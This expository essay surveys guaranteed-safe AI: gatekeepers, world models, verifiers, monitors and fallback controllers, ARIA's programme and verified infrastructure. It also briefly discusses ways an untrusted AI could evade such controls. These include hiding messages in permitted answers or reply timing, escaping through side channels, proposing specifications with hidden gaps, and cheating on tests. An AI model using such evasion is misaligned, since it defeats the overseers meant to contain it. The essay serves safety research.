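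The verifier has the longest scale, from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative result. Developers run ad hoc tests at level 1, standard tests at level 2 and randomised tests at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 use fuzzing, in which a tool feeds inputs to the AI and adjusts them based on its responses to make it fail. At level 5, the tool also examines the AI's internal states. A verifier at level 6 or 7 would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and at level 8 developers also know how much remains uncovered when they stop.

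Level 9 requires a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is no higher than the verifier's figure. A proof that the probability is zero is a special case. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people who understand the checker can trust a proof they have not read.

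They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. But their definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows asymptotic guarantees, which hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. A revised version of Dalrymple's plan for ARIA widened its aims to include level 7. The word "guarantee" is hard to justify at that level, because an estimate that would be right after an infinite run may be badly wrong after a week.

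A strong verifier also can't make up for a weak world model. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator is rigorous, but nobody understands the simulator. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, stresses that predictive accuracy alone does not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions.

The paper's proposed applications differ in how much the world model must cover. For an AI that translates programs from C into Rust, the model only has to cover the inputs the programs may receive and what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a model of the human body for a medical diagnosis agent, and a model of the climate's complex dynamics for an agent that stabilises the climate.

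### An upper bound on harm

In the paper's formal definition, an AI's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. The world model takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because engineers don't always know the odds. They may know them for a component that fails once in 10,000 uses. In other cases they can list what might happen but have no basis for assigning odds, which is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight.

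The guarantee then has this form:

P(harm) ≤ p, for every probability distribution P that the world model allows.

Suppose engineers know that a valve's chance of failure is either 1% or 20%, but have no idea which. The guarantee requires them to use 20%, rather than the 10.5% they would get by treating the two as equally likely, because it has to hold in the worst case the model allows.

Dalrymple and colleagues would handle human behaviour in the same way. An accurate and readable model of a person would be an AGI, so they would instead list the ways each person might behave and require safety in all of them. This is sensible, but if the list includes everything a person might conceivably do, very few useful actions will pass verification.

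Dalrymple gives a sample specification in which p is 1 in 10,000. It limits the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing and the same chance events had occurred. A medical AI would not be responsible for the death of a patient who would have died anyway. But an AI that noticed a fire and didn't raise the alarm would also meet the specification, since doing nothing would have had the same result.

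Such a bound means little without the period and the number of systems it covers. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm each day has about a 31% chance of causing harm at some point in ten years. If 10,000 independent systems each carry that risk once, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 63%.

By proof, people usually mean a bound of zero, which the packet filters had for memory access. Even that bound holds only relative to a model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much confidence should remain once the model's possible errors are taken into account. If a policy is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, people should believe the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million gives 99.9%, while an ε of one in a thousand gives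 37%.

Engineers have to estimate ε from experience because no proof can supply it, so the final figure depends partly on the kind of evidence that the framework was supposed to improve on. The framework is still an improvement, because engineers test a written model of, for example, a power grid instead of everything an AI might do to the grid.

Some critics think the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that people most fear AIs that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such planning is possible, accurate world models must be too. This is only partly convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every way an action could go wrong, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. The AI's own knowledge may also be in a form no human can audit. They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about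 the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them.

### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple's plan for ARIA turns the three components into a procedure for deploying an AI. A gatekeeper, a verified component that lets an AI act only with an acceptable proof or bound, enforces it. With the later additions to the plan, the workflow goes roughly as follows:

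1. Experts write the world model and the specification with the help of AI assistants, after the people affected have discussed what risks they will accept. Humans review every change, as programmers review changes to code.
2. Developers train an AI for the task, and train it to be easy to verify as well as good at its job.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that, under all plausible starting conditions, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p.
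4. A verified proof checker examines the proof. If it rejects the proof, the developers go back to an earlier step.
5. The developers deploy the AI together with a verified fallback controller, which is less good at the job but safe in a wider range of conditions. The fallback takes over whenever the system cannot verify what the main AI wants to do.
6. A run-time monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows. If they disagree, the fallback takes over.

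The fallback is necessary because many systems cannot simply stop. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where switching off the controller while the car is moving would be unsafe.

Engineers can verify the whole AI before deployment or check each action as the AI proposes it. Checking single actions avoids analysing every situation in advance, but the verifier must be fast enough to keep up. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that applies only actions a trusted verifier has accepted and substitutes a verified repair when it has no acceptable action. The safety proof holds for any source of proposals, but it assumes that a safe repair always exists.

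*Containment Verification* (2026) applies a similar idea to the ordinary software that connects an AI agent to the outside world. The proof assumes the AI could output any action, and shows that the software enforces its safety rules in every case.

The plan also had the political aim of building a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann, the programme's new director, judged in her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on this had become less likely.

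### A tank that must stay at or below 90

Suppose an AI controls the water in a tank whose level must never exceed 90. At each step, the AI can drain up to 5 units or add up to 10, in whole units. Rain then adds an amount the AI cannot predict. The world model assumes that this disturbance is between 0 and 2 and gives no odds for the values in between. Unless the tank runs dry:

next level = current level + AI's action + disturbance,

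where draining counts as a negative action. The gatekeeper assumes the worst disturbance, so it permits an action only if the current level plus the action plus 2 is at most 90.

| Current level | Actions the gatekeeper permits | Highest possible next level |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Add up to 8, add nothing, or drain | 90 |
| 87 | Add 1, add nothing, or drain | 90 |
| 88 | Add nothing, or drain | 90 |
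| 90 | Drain at least 2 | 90 |

The fallback controller always drains 5. Even from level 90 with the worst disturbance, it brings the tank down to 87, so there is always a safe action for the gatekeeper to permit. Since the tank starts at or below 90 and every permitted action keeps it there, the level never exceeds 90, even if the AI tries to flood the building.

The gatekeeper also rejects some harmless actions. At level 80, it rejects a proposal to add 9 because nobody can predict the rain, although the tank would exceed its limit only if the disturbance were above 1. Rice's theorem would also limit a gatekeeper that had to judge arbitrary programs, and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) derives a similar limit for AI guardrails.

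If the drain could remove only 1 unit per step, the level could rise by 1 at every step even with the drain fully open, and no controller could keep it within the limit forever. But the gatekeeper could still guarantee that the level would stay within the limit for ten steps from any starting level up to 80. After that, engineers would have to verify the system again or shut it down. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest such time limits as a way to make proofs easier.

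The world model can also include known probabilities. Suppose the full-strength drain jams with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, independently, and the AI runs for 100 steps. The level can exceed 90 only if the drain jams at least once, which has a probability of just under 1%. The true risk may be far lower, because a jam does no harm when the tank is half empty. The bound holds however the rain varies between 0 and 2.

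If the true disturbance is 7, the tank goes from level 90 to 90 − 5 + 7 = 92 even with the drain fully open. This exceeds the limit, but the proof is still valid because it showed only that the level stays at or below 90 if the disturbance is at most 2.

The monitor would detect this at once, since the model allowed only a level between 85 and 87, but in this case that would be too late. Engineers could leave a margin by having the gatekeeper aim for 85 instead of 90. One disturbance of 7 would then take the tank to 90 at most, and the monitor could hand control to the fallback. The fallback drains 5 at every step, which keeps the tank within the limit for any disturbance up to 5, including some that the AI's normal operation couldn't handle. If the disturbance stays at 7, however, the tank gains 2 units a step whatever the controller does, and someone has to remove the water another way.

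### Other routes to a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that their approach may not be the only way to get quantitative guarantees. Researchers might use mechanistic interpretability to extract a readable policy from a neural network and prove safety properties of that policy directly. They would not need a separate world model, which would be a great advantage where nobody can build a good one.

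"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" suggests that a readable world model will often be easier to produce than a readable policy, because the rules of a domain can be much simpler than skill at it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has written down a readable policy for playing chess as well as the best programs. The paper treats which is easier in a given field as an empirical question. Chess is a favourable example for its argument, since the rules are complete and well known. In medicine, a readable policy for one narrow decision might be simpler than a model of the body.

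They also don't want the framework to replace testing. Nobody knows when AI will reach a given level of danger, so they recommend funding cheap methods that give some assurance now alongside expensive ones that may give more later.

### Ammann's reply to critics

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She describes the framework as safety engineering, a way to contain a powerful AI that nobody trusts while still getting useful work out of it. She thinks some critics misunderstood the framework, which doesn't guarantee "100% safety" and is not meant to give an AI good intentions.

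One of those critics had written in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that advocates expected proofs of a 0% failure rate for complex systems in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied in the comments that the specification can include probabilities of harm. The 2024 paper does allow this, although Tegmark and Omohundro made the misreading easy by writing about guarantees like laws of physics.

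Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model and that no model matches the world exactly, but she argues that an exact match isn't necessary. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 is vague, but a proof can safely rely on it as long as the prediction is true. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, which means it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that can't. Engineers who use one don't need complete data about the starting conditions.

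She offers Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot as an example of a rough model that worked. The robot trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat, and this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. She notes, however, that the simulation had no certified limit on its error. The robot is evidence that simplified models can be useful, but it is much harder to show that they are sound.

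Critics also expect proofs to cover only short periods. Ammann thinks that may be enough, and describes a design called black-box simplex. The verifier only has to show that, over the next couple of steps, the fallback controller could still bring the system back to safety. If it can't show this, the fallback takes over. The tank's gatekeeper likewise checks only one step ahead, because full drainage is safe from any permitted level.

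A very capable AI could also hide harmful messages in answers that pass every check. At level 80, the tank's gatekeeper permits 14 different actions, from draining 5 to adding 8, so each choice could carry nearly four bits of information. Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. If the AI had to add as much water as the gatekeeper allowed, it could only add 8 or decline to answer, which limits it to one bit. For problems with many good answers, she would accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice can carry. A commenter pointed out that the time an AI takes to reply could also carry a message.

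Ammann intends the framework for AIs that could greatly help criminals or copy themselves out of a laboratory, but that could not discover new physical principles by computation alone. An AI that understood physics better than the people who built the world model might act through effects the model leaves out. She also wants to use the framework in domains that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for problems that depend on what particular individuals will do, or for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

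Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another of the critics she was answering, was unpersuaded. He complained that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but switch to near-future AI in general to argue that the world needs them. He also said that run-time monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. The tank example shows why he is wrong about monitoring. The guarantee holds only while the disturbance is at most 2, and the operators use the monitor to detect when it exceeds that limit.

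His first complaint is harder to answer. General-purpose assistants and agents work in natural language and deal with individual people, and Ammann sets such cases aside. She replies that many narrow applications could add up to a substantial benefit, especially if they secured the power grids, water supplies and software that a rogue AI would otherwise attack.

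## The case for verifying infrastructure before AI behaviour

Hatfield-Dodds's complaint has less force against researchers who don't claim to prove that an AI will behave safely, be honest or give good advice. Some want to use proofs only where they can write a precise specification, which mostly means in the software and hardware that AI runs on or could attack. They would prove, for example, that a server rejects forged credentials, or that one program can't read another's memory.

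*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Its reasoning is that AI agents may act in ways people can't fully monitor and look for weaknesses in the systems around them. Even if engineers prove only the properties they can define formally, an agent will have far fewer weaknesses to exploit.

### What a verified module protects against

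A computer can fail its owner because the code doesn't meet the specification or because the specification itself is wrong. Proving that the code meets the specification addresses only the first problem.

Suppose a bank proves that its payment server makes a transfer only if the account holder's cryptographic key has signed it. No malformed message can then make the server pay without a signature. Attackers can still steal the key or trick the account holder into signing. They may even be able to work out the key from tiny differences in how long the server takes to reply. These timing differences are a side channel, a leak through some physical effect that the specification leaves out.

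Advocates of verifying infrastructure first treat a verified module as one imperfect layer of defence among several. Verification's main attraction is mathematical certainty, but the module still has to work alongside people, cables and a great deal of unverified software.

Advocates of verifying infrastructure first also choose carefully what to specify. The easiest case is a pure function, code that computes an output from an input and does nothing else, so a specification can cover all its behaviour. Human values are the hardest, because any formal statement of them would have gaps, and a capable AI under pressure to satisfy the statement would find the gaps. Most infrastructure lies in between, because firewalls and operating systems also have to send messages and change stored data.

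Hardening infrastructure would help against ordinary criminals and could also slow an AI that had copied itself out of a laboratory and needed computers, money and electricity. A power company worried only about criminals would stop spending on security when the next improvement cost more than it saved. The possibility of a far more capable attacker could justify spending much more, but most of the benefit would go to people other than the company's shareholders.

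Advocates would use the same tools to confine AI. As in the chemical plant example, an AI could affect the outside world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification. Advocates concede that a sufficiently superhuman AI could probably still escape through a side channel. They are betting that AI will become superhuman at finding proofs well before it becomes that dangerous, which would leave time to use the proofs. This order is plausible because mathematics gives an AI quick and reliable feedback, but it is not guaranteed.

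### Why ARIA changed course

Safeguarded AI, the £59m ARIA programme that Dalrymple designed around gatekeepers, is the clearest example of a move towards this position. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA originally divided the work into three areas. The first would build mathematical tools, and ARIA's list of funded projects includes 22 on theory. Together, these projects were to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and proof certificates. In the second area, ARIA would give £18m to a non-profit organisation to develop AI that could use the tools. In the third, other teams would apply the resulting "gatekeeper AI" to problems such as running energy networks and planning clinical trials.

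ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids for the £18m. ARIA (2025) asked for full proposals by 1 October, with work to start at the beginning of 2026. It then cancelled the competition without choosing a winner.

Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and models had also exceeded expectations on tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities that ARIA had planned to fund. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed.

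In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann attributes the change partly to faster AI progress. She also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so she focused on making society more resilient instead.

The first reason is an argument against paying for specialised AI, but not against gatekeepers, which should, if anything, be cheaper to build with AI that is better at proofs. The second reason matters more for the choice between the two positions. Gatekeepers protect the world from dangerous AI only if nearly everybody with a dangerous AI uses one, whereas a water company that installs a verified firewall is safer whatever China or the United States decides. This is the best practical argument for starting with infrastructure, but it doesn't apply to Tegmark and Omohundro's global hardware scheme.

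### Tools for AI agents that write proofs

Ammann moved the £18m into the tooling work. She wants to solve the problem that AI agents can write software much faster than people can check it. She cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help. The testers estimated that the job would take 2 to 17 weeks of human engineering work.

Engineers describe computer programs, chemical reactions and random failures in different mathematical languages, which makes it hard to prove anything about a system that includes all of them. The theory teams are looking for a common foundation for building and combining these languages. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases.

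Existing proof tools are designed for a person typing into text files. ARIA wants a database in which many AI agents can store programs, specifications and proofs, work on separate copies, and merge the results. The database could reject changes that lack a valid proof, so any theorem in it would be true as long as the proof checker and its axioms were sound. Adding a fact wouldn't require rechecking everything.

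The database would also store certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a system a number that falls as the system settles. Suppose a controller halves a power grid's deviation from its target frequency at every step. The square of the deviation then falls to a quarter of its previous value, which proves that the grid returns to its target. Nobody can write a Lyapunov function by hand for a complicated grid run by a neural network. Ammann hopes that AI can learn such a function and a small trusted program can check it.

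People would still have to decide what to prove. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These tools should help, but a few people supervising many AI agents may have to approve specifications faster than they can understand them.

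The programme also deals with institutions. A regulator who receives a proof from a company needs to know that it applies to the system the company is actually running, and may need to check the proof without seeing trade secrets. Someone also has to choose the acceptable level of risk, and Ammann wants the people affected to have a say.

Dalrymple said in the interview that ARIA would release the toolkit openly so that AI companies could train models with it. A model trained to pass tests can cheat by writing code that works only on those tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case. But training on proofs would also reward a model for finding bugs in the proof checker. ARIA also has no control over the models, so its safety programme would be helping companies make them more capable in the hope that defenders benefit most.

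### A firewall that comes with a proof

Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent commands over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now use the internet. The firewall would protect a connection between two points, such as a control room and a pumping station.

The specification might require the pumping station to receive a command only if the control room sent it and nobody altered it on the way. This specification is more demanding than the safety policy for Necula and Lee's packet filters, which did not cover whether a filter let the right messages through. It is still far easier to write than a specification of what makes a command wise. If an employee in the control room orders the pumps to flood a street, the firewall should deliver the order.

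On 20 May 2026, ARIA put £20m behind this approach in a call for cybersecurity proposals. ARIA argues that attackers have an advantage only because of how people currently build software. In what it calls "pure cyber", attackers can only send bits through wires. They succeed by finding an input that makes the code do something its designers didn't intend. If engineers can specify everything the code may do and prove that it does nothing else, no such input exists.

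The conclusion follows, but ARIA's definition of "pure cyber" excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or use physical side channels. ARIA says defenders need other layers of protection against these. It estimates that cyberattacks cost several trillion pounds a year, that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40% of that cost, and that a robust solution would be worth a trillion pounds or more. The trillion-pound figure assumes that verified software would replace nearly everything attackers now exploit, and that attackers who can't break the code won't switch to tricking its users, though many surely would.

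ARIA plans to fund three to six "blue teams", at about £2.5m to £3.5m each, to build and verify software that other organisations could use. The teams work in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and proving a component, then an independent red team spends a week trying to break it. The blue team then studies the red team's report and chooses its next target. Blue teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that anybody can look for gaps.

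The red team is a sensible addition because it can attack the assumptions behind a proof. It can watch the work during the first six weeks, so it begins its attacks with some knowledge of the project. Even so, surviving a week of attacks is much weaker evidence than surviving years of them. ARIA planned to start the first projects in September 2026, but according to its programme page, the successful applicants are still to be announced in the coming months. So far, the programme shows which approaches well-informed people think are worth trying, but it has not yet shown that they work.

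Ammann wants to move on to larger, messier systems as the tools improve. Her possible applications include processors, medical-device controllers, water treatment and the day-to-day operation of energy systems. For some of these, she proposes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof about how the three behave together. This closely resembles the gatekeeper workflow, so she has postponed the original idea more than abandoned it.

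Her list also includes models of epidemics, the climate and the economy. Often nobody can prove such a model correct, because scientists disagree about what causes what. She suggests checking the models for consistency instead. This would be useful to scientists, but a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about the disease.

### The WireGuard example

ARIA's call includes a detailed example based on WireGuard, a program that creates encrypted tunnels between computers. Many organisations use it to decide which devices can reach their private networks. Another program, the control plane, sends each device a list of the other devices, with their keys and how to reach them.

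Suppose an employee loses a laptop that could reach the company's payroll server. An administrator revokes its access, and the control plane should then make sure nothing accepts the laptop's old key. If the server was replacing its own keys at that moment, or hadn't yet received the latest instructions, the laptop might keep its access. A tester could try a few such sequences, but a proof would have to cover every possible order of enrolments, key changes, policy changes and revocations.

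The specification requires that only authenticated and authorised devices can learn about or reach the devices that the company's policy allows. The attacker in the example can read or tamper with the control plane's messages, try to enrol an unauthorised device, or take over one legitimate device and use it to reach others.

The proof would assume that WireGuard's encrypted tunnels work and that whoever issues identities gives them to the right people. An attacker who persuades the help desk to register a new laptop would therefore get in, even though the control plane met its specification. The company would still be much better off, because it could concentrate on the help desk.

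Researchers have already proved security properties of WireGuard's handshake, the exchange of messages in which two computers agree on keys. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, aims to prove that the roughly 1,200 lines of code that carry out the handshake in the Linux kernel follow the protocol and use memory safely. The project, *High Voltage*, is linked to the American research institute RAND. If the attempt fails, Galois plans to document exactly where the tools or the AI fell short.

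This is a good test because the engineers didn't choose or write the code to suit a proof. It covers only 1,200 lines, while the Linux kernel has tens of millions. Success would show that AI can help verify a well-chosen component of a legacy system, but failure on so little code would suggest that verifying much more within a few years is unlikely.

### Protecting the computers that AI runs on

An AI company's servers are another natural target. An attacker who got into them could steal a model's weights, read customers' private messages or change the model's answers. In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure*, a RAND report on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

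ARIA is funding Keystone, a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL that aims to build verified software for serving language models (running them and returning their answers to users). A proof about such software could establish that one customer's data never reaches another customer. The proof wouldn't require explaining how the model works, and it wouldn't show that the model's answers were true or harmless.

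Alastair Donaldson, one of the researchers behind Keystone, has good reason to be cautious about formal methods. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), he recalls that he spent 2003 to 2015 mainly on them but struggled to make them work on large programs. One colleague told him to change field if he wanted to have an impact. He moved to fuzzing, which offers no guarantees but quickly found real bugs in programs with millions of lines of code.

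Donaldson changed his mind because he found the AI models of late 2025 much better at writing formal proofs. With their help, he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. His change of mind is encouraging because he knows the field's failures so well. But the proof concerned a theoretical result about generating random data, and he presents Keystone as a way to find out how far the method extends to real software.

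A stricter design is possible if people are willing to give up convenience. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centers that could protect trained models from the most capable governments. The design divides the computers into isolated parts, connects some parts through devices that let data flow only one way, and uses verified protocols for communication between them. The components have as few features as possible, which also makes them easier to verify.

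The RAND researchers think existing technology is enough to build such a data centre, but its operators would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. A company that sells a chatbot to millions of people and updates it every few weeks could hardly work this way.

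Armed forces have an interest in such systems. In *Provable Security*, a presentation for the US Department of War, Shull (2026) described work on a strategy to bring formal methods into national defence.

### What stays unsolved

Secure infrastructure gives little protection against an AI that has permission to use it. If a company lets an AI agent manage its accounts and the agent sends money to the wrong place, a verified payment system will still process the transfer. An AI could also harm people through conversation, for example by helping someone design a weapon or persuading someone to hand over a password. Wei Dai's objection that a provably correct voting system wouldn't prevent a bioweapon applies to nearly everything in ARIA's call.

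The approach also relies on AI more than it first appears to. A proof checker will reject a false proof from a dishonest AI, but Ammann wants AI to help write the specifications as well, and no checker can verify that a specification matches what people wanted. An AI that wanted to leave itself a way in could suggest a specification with a subtle gap. Ammann acknowledges that the benefits depend on how aligned and reliable the models are, and lists as an open question whether to assume they will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

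Someone also has to install the verified software. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a proposal on an internet forum, singles out industrial control systems and the software used by small banks and hospitals, because the companies that sell these products lack proper incentives to secure them. It suggests training many more computer scientists to harden such software with AI and formal methods. More people could then do this work, but the companies would have no new reason to hire them.

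Supporters of the more ambitious programme can accept most of this, and they take it as a reason to go further. Since Omohundro also puts the modest projects first, the two sides largely agree about what to do next. They disagree about how to handle the gap between the specification and the world, which Omohundro would rather try to close than compensate for with extra layers of defence.

His side would do this by including attacks on a model's assumptions in the model itself. Mechanical engineers, for instance, have good models of how much weight a steel beam can bear, but an enemy who tampered with its manufacture could make it fail well below that weight. The answer is to model the manufacturing too, and require a proof that nobody can tamper with it undetected. This would stop that attack, but the new proof would depend on the instruments that inspect the steel, which an attacker could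 target next.

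## The case that proofs cannot guarantee safety in the physical world

Sceptics doubt that anyone can keep extending models of physical things until they guarantee safety, even if a model of a steel beam is better when it covers how the beam was made as well as how much it can bear. Andrew Dickson made this case in an August 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, which drew many long replies from Omohundro. Dickson accepts that formal verification works on software, but he doesn't expect it to give strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term, because those threats involve machines, bodies and minds that nobody can describe precisely enough.

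Advocates had made the claim he was attacking. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems as formal systems. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he meant "provable" in the strong sense that the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

### A proof that stopped short of the landing

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck on part of the lander's computer system. PropCheck explored every state the design could reach, whereas a simulation follows one run at a time, so it could rule out design errors for all permitted inputs. The proof didn't cover the descent itself, or even whether a transistor in the computer would fail on the way down.

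About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If each failure has a single cause, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

Dickson concludes that nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods. His test case is self-driving cars, because they rely heavily on AI and their makers have strong reasons to want proofs. Engineers use formal methods on a car's internal models, but its sensors are noisy, it may miscount the people around it, and no manufacturer sells a car with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson argues that such proofs would be so valuable that, if they were remotely practical, we would already have several examples.

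One commenter gave the example of a formal verification of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, that researchers published in 2015. Another pointed out that the proof covered only part of the problem and assumed that planes respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. The researchers used simulations to study many of the issues the proof had uncovered. Omohundro thought this was better than what we usually have, though he regards every unproved part as a potential vulnerability.

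Omohundro accepts that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. He also blames a culture of sloppy programming, which persisted even though Alan Turing had shown in 1949 how to prove a program correct. He expects stronger attackers and AI that is good at mathematics to change this. His answer is fair for software, where people knew how to write proofs but mostly didn't bother, but it is less convincing for drones, because nobody has a method for proving them harmless.

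He objected more strongly to the phrase "short periods". The world has about five million bridges, and many have stood for centuries. Engineers have equations for them, tables of material properties, and a good idea of when their models apply. Omohundro would write these rules in Lean, so that "this design follows the rules" becomes a theorem. Anyone could then check a bridge design without trusting the engineer.

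A commenter replied that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stay up. He said he could deliberately design a bridge that followed the rules and still collapsed. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices probably wouldn't survive a powerful adversary, and said the rules would have to cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. The record of bridges is good evidence that models of physical things can stay accurate for a very long time, but weak evidence of how those models would hold up against an AI searching for their gaps.

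### Whether known physics closes the gap

Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro answered that physics has a complete set for everyday purposes. He relied on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary experience. Carroll excludes black holes, neutron stars, the early universe and energies above 10¹¹ electronvolts. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts, so ordinary machines operate far below that limit.

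One commenter offered to bet at high odds that some common experience depends on physics we don't yet understand. Another, who had worked on molecular simulations, thought Carroll was right and used the freezing point of water to explain why. He argued that the known laws alone would give the correct temperature if we had unlimited computing power. Real computers can't do this, because physicists can simulate only about two protons or neutrons from the laws governing quarks, and an oxygen nucleus has 16.

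Physicists therefore change theories as they go up in scale. They replace quarks with nuclei, then work with nuclei and electrons, and eventually treat water as a fluid. The defender of physics thought that physicists generally know what they leave out at each step and why they can.

The first commenter thought this was too generous. People who model optical fibres make different simplifications from people who model friction, and there is no general method for getting from one level of description to the next. Researchers usually find the right approximation by measuring the thing they want to explain. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory and had never seen water freeze would not know what kinds of ice form under high pressure. He thought engineers manage despite this because they build things much stronger than the models require.

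The defender had a good example of scientific honesty. For decades, the main method of calculating the electrical properties of semiconductors from basic physics underestimated one important property, the band gap. Everybody knew this, so researchers clearly weren't adjusting their calculations to get the right answer. But the example also supports the sceptics, because it shows that a calculation can start from well-tested laws and still be wrong, and a safety proof needs a guaranteed limit on the error.

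By the end, the defender said he was arguing only a narrow point about physics and probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification. These positions seem compatible, since Carroll's claim can be true even if engineers have no usable model of a ship or a cell.

Omohundro also concedes that physicists haven't formally justified two of the steps between levels, from quantum equations to the probabilities of measurements and from individual particles to the statistical behaviour of matter. He would add both as axioms and watch for an AI able to control matter finely enough to violate them. He would like a precise probability that such an assumption is false, but doesn't think we have the philosophical foundations to calculate one. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for confidence in a proof needs much the same kind of number.

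### Attacks from below the model

Even a good model can fail if an attacker exploits a level of physical detail it leaves out. Suppose a proof based on a computer's circuit diagram shows that a program can't change memory cell 2. In an attack called rowhammer, the program rapidly changes the neighboring cells, 1 and 3, and the electromagnetic disturbance alters cell 2 without the program writing to it.

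*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses rowhammer to explain why the book doesn't call for safety proofs. It answers "No" to its title question because a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle. Someone can think proofs are hopeless and still think AI is extremely dangerous, as the book does. It argues that anyone who builds superintelligence with today's knowledge will predictably kill everyone, and the website compares the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where faulty seat belts are beside the point.

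Omohundro draws the opposite lesson from the same attack. Memory chips have become more vulnerable as manufacturers have made them denser, and attackers have found ways around the fixes. He wants a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic behaviour that AI could use to work out every dangerous pattern of memory access. AI would then rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns.

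An attacker wouldn't agree to have a program rewritten, so the computer would also have to refuse programs that lacked such a proof. The new model might still leave out some other physical effect, but a proof could rule out a whole class of known attacks at once, which would be a big improvement on fixing them one by one.

### Proving bounds instead of predicting behaviour

Some of the sceptics' arguments assume that a proof requires a detailed prediction. One commenter pointed out that even three bodies moving under gravity are hard to predict far ahead, let alone a neural network the size of a brain. Omohundro replied that a proof often only has to establish a limit on what a system can do, and gave the example of a weight on a spring.

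Let m be the weight's mass, v its speed, x its distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring. Without friction, the total energy E never changes:

E = ½mv² + ½kx².

Because ½mv² can't be negative, ½kx² can't exceed E, so the weight never gets further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With an energy E of 1 joule and a stiffness k of 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 centimetres. We can know this limit holds for any length of time without calculating the weight's position at each moment, but it stops holding if somebody pushes the weight.

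The commenter doubted that anyone would find such neat shortcuts for complicated thinking systems. Omohundro agreed that the detailed behaviour of such systems is likely to be hard to predict, but said people could still constrain them and prove that the constraints hold.

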